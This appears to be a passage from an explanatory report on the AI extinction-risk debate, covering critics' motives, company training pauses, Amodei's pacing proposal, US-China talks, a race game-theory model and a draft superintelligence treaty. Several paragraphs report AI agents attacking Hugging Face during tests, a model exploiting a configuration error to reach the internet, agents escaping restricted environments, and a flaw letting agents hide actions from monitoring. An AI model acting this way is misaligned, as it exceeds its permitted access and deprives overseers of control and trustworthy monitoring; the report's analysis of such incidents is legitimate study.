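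Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that resources are scarce and more urgent harms should come first. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being distracted, so the experiments can't refute it. But whether present harms are more urgent depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which the two sides dispute. Money for preventing extinction could also come from the far larger sums that companies spend on making AI more capable, rather than from work on bias.

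### A resignation before two share sales

Suspicion that extinction warnings are advertising grew after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

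Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report, said some sceptics thought such warnings made AI seem powerful and worth a large investment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". It added that the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders can't yet observe.

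In the thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates into Croatian, Coxon had already denied that the fear was a marketing trick. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Jacob Coxon's finances partly support him. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his stock, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). But he kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" at Stanford University in November. He also said he liked money, and after people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

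Coxon may have been less open about his publicity. The news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had helped arrange his media appearances, though he had told Fox News that he hadn't worked with third parties on his campaign. If the report is right, his answer was misleading, but the firm is linked to AI safety advocates, so the arrangement looks more like campaigning than advertising for Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* adds that the firm's clients have included Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction.

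Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because politicians used them to call for hearings and for pauses that could cut the companies' revenue. The warnings' effect on share sales is harder to judge. Sam Altman said that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concerns about safety. But Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an Israeli news report, says OpenAI may have planned to wait anyway. Anthropic went ahead in November with the largest share offering ever, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. It ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, but nobody knows what investors would have paid if Coxon had left quietly.

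### Sincere but mistaken

The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler criticism, which would stand even if Coxon was sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He thinks the companies now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists therefore assumed that the people who build AI must know best, and seldom asked where their claims came from.

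Ball is right to question that assumption. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes the related point that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting.

But Ball goes too far in presenting extinction as a story the industry imposed. The warnings are much older than today's AI companies, and he himself mentions those from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

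The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the employees are sincere and finds this more disturbing than if they were not. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) responds to Coxon and his colleagues, including Evan Hubinger and his estimate of more than 10%. Newport complains that they say they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. His objection to their conduct would be fair even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

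The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argued that the danger is imaginary for now. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that self-improving models are an old Silicon Valley trope. These are claims about technology, so evidence on AI progress is more relevant to judging them than anyone's motives are.

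### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a claim deserves, but not whether it is true. Suppose you give a danger a 10% chance before hearing a warning. If the speaker would give the warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise your estimate to 25%. If a company would give the warning equally often in either case, because fear sells its products, your estimate should stay at 10%. The company's motive is then a reason to disregard the warning as evidence, but not to think the danger less likely than you did before.

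People on the other side have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a broad slowdown, which would cost their companies money. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* points out that Peter Thiel, who warned early on that fear could lead to too much regulation, has invested in several AI companies. Critics of the companies can also benefit, since a whistleblower may get podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group.

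One way to avoid this problem is to listen to experts who don't work for AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Russell and Tegmark are university professors, and Tegmark says an unrestrained race would bring a chance "way above 50%" of losing control within a few decades (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). In the same report, Melanie Mitchell, also outside the industry, says today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI will do soon but calls his account of the companies plausible. Leaving out company employees therefore removes the suspicion of marketing, but the remaining experts are about as divided as the whole group.

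### Rules that favour large firms

A company might also exaggerate a danger to obtain rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, two journalists warned that attributing intentions to AI plays into industry narratives that seem to push for favourable regulation. They gave no example of such a rule, but a flat licence fee would favour large companies. A fee of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, and all of it for a company with $20 million.

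Licensing rules could benefit large AI companies whoever proposes them. Russell, who has no AI company to protect, wants governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. Legislators can limit the advantage by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers. The California bill that Newsom vetoed focused on the largest models, and he rejected it partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. His objection suggests that fear of extinction does not always lead to legislation that suits the industry.

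### The dangers of drastic action

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even an honest warning can lead to a bad policy, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it guards against harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

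Narayanan and Kapoor expect government interventions to limit the spread of AI to grow. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI is harder to contain, because the main techniques for building it are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading might begin with limits on a few models, then require licences for others, ban free downloads and restrict where researchers can work. Narayanan and Kapoor want supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

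Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, security specialists paid people to report faults, automated their testing and repaired software faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. But the American government did try to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government and the courts later rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Limits on AI could similarly keep useful tools from defenders. They would also be a single barrier, so one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could leave an unprepared society exposed.

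The essay is about misuse, and part of its argument doesn't apply to loss of control. When a criminal misuses a model, restrictions on its developer fall on someone who didn't commit the crime. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face during the company's tests, so a rule about how companies test dangerous models would restrict the people responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about rivals applies to both dangers, because stopping a few companies would cause only a short delay if others continued.

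Many people who worry about AI share their fear of concentrated power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that a company that managed to control superintelligence would give a "tiny handful of people" more power than anyone has ever had. So if a government never intervenes, power could still become dangerously concentrated in private hands.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some mistakes are permanent. The United States could abandon its encryption policy once people saw what was wrong with it, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, acknowledges that this uncertainty makes waiting attractive, but warns that "delay carries its own risks". It proposes that governments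 build the institutions they may need before they know exactly how they will use them.

Suppose a government needs three years to set up a competent AI inspectorate, and clear evidence of danger arrives one year before a disaster. If the government hasn't begun by then, it can only hope for the best or order an emergency shutdown. Neglecting ordinary measures now therefore makes extraordinary ones more likely later, as Narayanan and Kapoor also predict. But emergency powers can be hard to reverse too, so the argument from irreversibility favours early steps that a later government could drop if the danger faded, rather than the strongest possible measure.

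### What ten experts fear

In November 2026 WIRED asked ten experts about the dangers of AI. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian news report, describes the answers of six, none of whom gave extinction as their main worry. Heidy Khlaaf feared that unreliable models would cause accidents in nuclear systems. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, named dangerous pathogens. Kapoor expected cyberattackers to gain a temporary advantage over defenders. Yoshua Bengio feared that companies and countries competing for dominance would concentrate power.

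The other two chose slower harms. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project worried that new jobs would lack social protections, and cited a Stanford study that found a 19% employment shortfall among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, saw students turning to AI before they had struggled with a problem themselves. He thought a generation might not master basic academic ideas if schools took ten years to adapt.

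Most of the experts on the panel named a danger in their own field, so the answers aren't a ranking of all the risks. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a person can take that danger seriously while naming another one first. The panel does show that an informed person can be alarmed about AI without ranking extinction first. It also shows some agreement about policy, since most of the experts thought safeguards weren't keeping up with the technology.

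### Measures that serve both agendas

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but in May the two had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. These measures, and two kinds of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would help against present harms as well as loss of control.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
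|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Check products for bias and privacy leaks | Check whether models resist correction |
| Published test results and incidents | Users learn which products have hurt people | Researchers learn how often agents break rules |
| Legal protection for outside testers | They can look for discrimination without fear of a lawsuit | They can look for deception in the same way |
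| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Fewer criminals get in | An escaped agent has fewer places to go |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A poisoner finds it harder to make a virus | An AI system does too |

The two agendas may also support each other less directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if convincing fake videos led rival governments to distrust everything they saw, those governments would find it harder to agree on limits for dangerous systems.

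The overlap is smaller for expensive measures. A long halt to developing more capable models might reduce the risk of losing control. But it would do little for someone an existing program has wrongly denied a loan, and correcting that program wouldn't help anyone control a superintelligence.

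## How governments and companies rank the risk in practice

Treaties, budgets and pauses are better evidence of how governments and companies rank the danger from AI than signed statements about extinction, because anyone can sign a statement without giving anything up. The table compares the arrangements for loss of control with those for three older dangers. The budgets are rounded figures from the mid-2020s.

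| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Nuclear weapons | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | International Asteroid Warning Network, NASA | World Health Organization (WHO) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No international body; national ones such as the UK AI Security Institute |
| Warning threshold | 1% chance of impact, for objects over about 10 metres | WHO's head declares an emergency on expert advice | Diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | None shared; companies set their own |
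| Binding treaty | None | International Health Regulations | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None |
| Power to inspect | None needed | Only with the country's consent | Yes, in countries that have accepted inspections | The UK institute has none and relies on companies' cooperation |
| Yearly budget | NASA: $250–300 million | WHO: about $2.1 billion | IAEA: over €400 million | UK institute: about £66 million |

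Ratios between the figures in the last row would be misleading because the figures cover different kinds of work. The WHO figure also covers work on malaria and childbirth, and the IAEA promotes nuclear medicine as well as inspecting plants. Neither figure includes what governments spend on their own hospitals or armed forces. The UK institute serves one country and also studies cyberattacks and biological weapons, while AI companies separately fund their own safety research.

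The other rows show that loss of control of AI is the only risk with no agreed warning. The European Union has done the most to fill that gap. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. The Act also lets the European Commission test those models itself. But it is a regional law, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

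A small budget doesn't show that officials think a danger is small. WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 after the United States announced that it was leaving, although pandemics had not become less dangerous. Governments also spend little on new dangers at first. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. The UK institute dates only from 2023. Officials may also spend little because their experts disagree, or because they fear a rival country will gain from any restraint. Still, one percent of British GDP, a share that Jones's calculations would easily justify for a 1% risk of extinction, is about 450 times the institute's budget, and the newness of the danger can't justify a gap that large for long.

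### Pledges and pauses at the companies

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore allows for a pause mainly when the company is far enough ahead that pausing would hurt it least.

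In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a global pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following month, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) noted that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary, so a person could sign without wanting a slowdown yet.

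The companies also paused some of their own training. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and in August the company announced it had halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

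OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, finding unknown flaws in common software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. Outside evaluators had meanwhile found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

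These pauses are evidence that the companies take loss of control seriously enough to give up some time, though not much. Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four months that AI's time horizon has recently taken to double. When OpenAI announced its return to training, it described stronger containment but did not claim that its models had become better aligned.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

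On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a stronger group of misaligned systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of infected computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

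Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. LeCun makes the same argument about early aircraft, but Amodei thinks the time for useful work has now come. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

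Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needs help from governments because, he notes, some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

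Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. That would do little about loss of control, which can happen during a company's own tests, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had already delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

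In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build AI first and that he thinks careful companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders cannot hold the company to that promise, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

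The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in order to set a safety example for the industry, and that this encourages other companies to race too. Amodei concedes a tension, because a company in the lead has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

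### Washington and Beijing

The American government has been less willing than the companies to slow down. President Trump played down the need for new checks the day after Amodei's September essay, although *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models. Instead, intelligence agencies can examine models before release under a voluntary arrangement, according to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state.

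On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed that internal and external auditors should assess their safety, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord in effect adopts a form of Amodei's first step but not the other two.

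China's response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of AI governance. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because he wants cooperation on safety while the United States continues to restrict chip exports to China.

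Even so, the two governments agreed in late September to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the American aims, which include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The channel would be the closest AI equivalent to the asteroid network's warnings, but it would connect only two governments.

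When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports, citing the Chinese state news agency, that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. The agreement would stop generals from handing decisions to a machine, but it doesn't address a machine that takes control without permission. At a summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", then added, "we have to watch it".

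### The midterm elections and public opinion

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The result is weak evidence about loss of control, because the poll combined two subjects in one answer. A voter angry about a data centre raising her electricity bill would have given the same reply as one who feared extinction. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) makes the sceptical case in more detail, noting that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and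 that some only changed zoning or required approval for new buildings. The Cato Institute favours light regulation, but it is right that no measure asked voters whether to slow AI itself.

In a national poll in September by AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". They may have feared for their jobs, their children or their survival, and the pollsters didn't ask them to rank AI against other dangers. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, and far more chose nuclear war than AI. That was three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed. The two results are compatible, since someone can want AI to slow down and still fear nuclear war more.

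In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has left committee, and both lapse when the present Congress ends in January.

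More moderate bills have a better chance of passing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she drafted with a Republican, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety group that plans to investigate serious incidents as they happen.

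According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law he opposes would need the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have helped propose measures to slow AI down, but as of early December Congress had passed no law aimed at loss of control.

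### Why each side may continue alone

The employees who signed the July letter said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. A simple game-theory model shows how this can happen even when every company would prefer that they all slow down.

Two firms each choose to slow down or to continue. If both slow down, each earns 60. If both continue, each earns 50, because they spend more on the race. If only one continues, it earns 100 and the other earns 10. A disaster would cost each firm 200, and the chance of one is zero if both slow down, 10% if one continues and 15% if both do. A firm that continues alone can therefore expect 80 (100 minus 10% of 200). The last column shows the same calculation with the chances of disaster tripled.

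| This firm | The other firm | This firm's result | Result if the risk is three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 60 | 60 |
| Continues | Slows down | 80 | 40 |
| Slows down | Continues | −10 | −50 |
| Continues | Continues | 20 | −40 |

At the lower risk, each firm does better by continuing, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 60 if the other slows down, and 20 instead of −10 if the other continues. Both firms therefore continue and get 20 each, although they could have had 60 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down won't solve it, because each firm gains by breaking the promise. They need a penalty of more than 20 for continuing.

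Once the risk triples, each firm does better by matching the other. Slowing down is better if the other firm slows down (60 versus 40), and continuing is slightly better if the other continues (−40 versus −50). Neither firm would gain by cheating on a slowdown, but both may keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop. In that case they need inspectors more than penalties, which is one reason Amodei puts embedded evaluators first.

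The same reasoning applies to countries, with military strength in place of profit. Trump's refusal to slow down and China's suspicion of Amodei are what one would expect if each government thinks the other would continue. The example also shows why a company's decision to continue doesn't reveal how dangerous it thinks AI is. In the last column, both firms expect a heavy loss and continue anyway. However, the numbers are invented, and a company can use the argument as an excuse. The argument does not justify skimping on security or ignoring alarms, as OpenAI did before the July attack, because those failures gave OpenAI no lasting advantage.

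### A treaty that takes the comparison literally

If losing control of AI deserves the same priority as nuclear war, it might deserve a similar treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft is stricter in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, because it would bind the two leading AI powers themselves.

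The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Free |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows, and training OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold ten times as high as this limit, at 10²⁵.

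To enforce the limit, governments would find the world's advanced chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody else could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². It would therefore be fairly easy for a small laboratory to break the rule on monitoring, but very hard to train a forbidden model in secret. Inspectors would work inside the large data centres at first, and tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later do some of the checking. To find hidden chips, governments would use sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

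Because better methods can make up for fewer chips, the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Sanctions and export controls would put pressure on countries that refused to join, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if it had to.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They admit it could also make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable when societies already take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely. That argument works only for readers who accept a figure near 10%. If the chance is 0.38%, as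 the superforecasters estimated, decades of delayed cures could kill more people than the treaty saved.

The ban on research is the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily detect dangerous research that needs only pencil and paper. Governments would also have to decide which parts of computer science people may study and publish. Scher and his colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which are much less dependable than monitoring hardware. The restrictions would also give a few officials great power over a technology that many people depend on. LeCun told TVW that he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

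Even tracking the chips may be harder than the draft treaty suggests. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a large customer of Nvidia, had smuggled restricted chips to China. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries until the Commerce Department moved to close that loophole in November. So a government that knows where a chip is may still not know who is using it. The treaty's inspectors would have more power than export officials, but they would have to find chips whose owners had strong reasons to hide them.

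The draft treaty depends most on its first two members, the United States and China. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they have drafted a version that governments could adopt in stages. They think delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, because chips are spreading and methods are improving. A government that wants the option of a halt later would therefore have to start counting chips before deciding whether it needs one.
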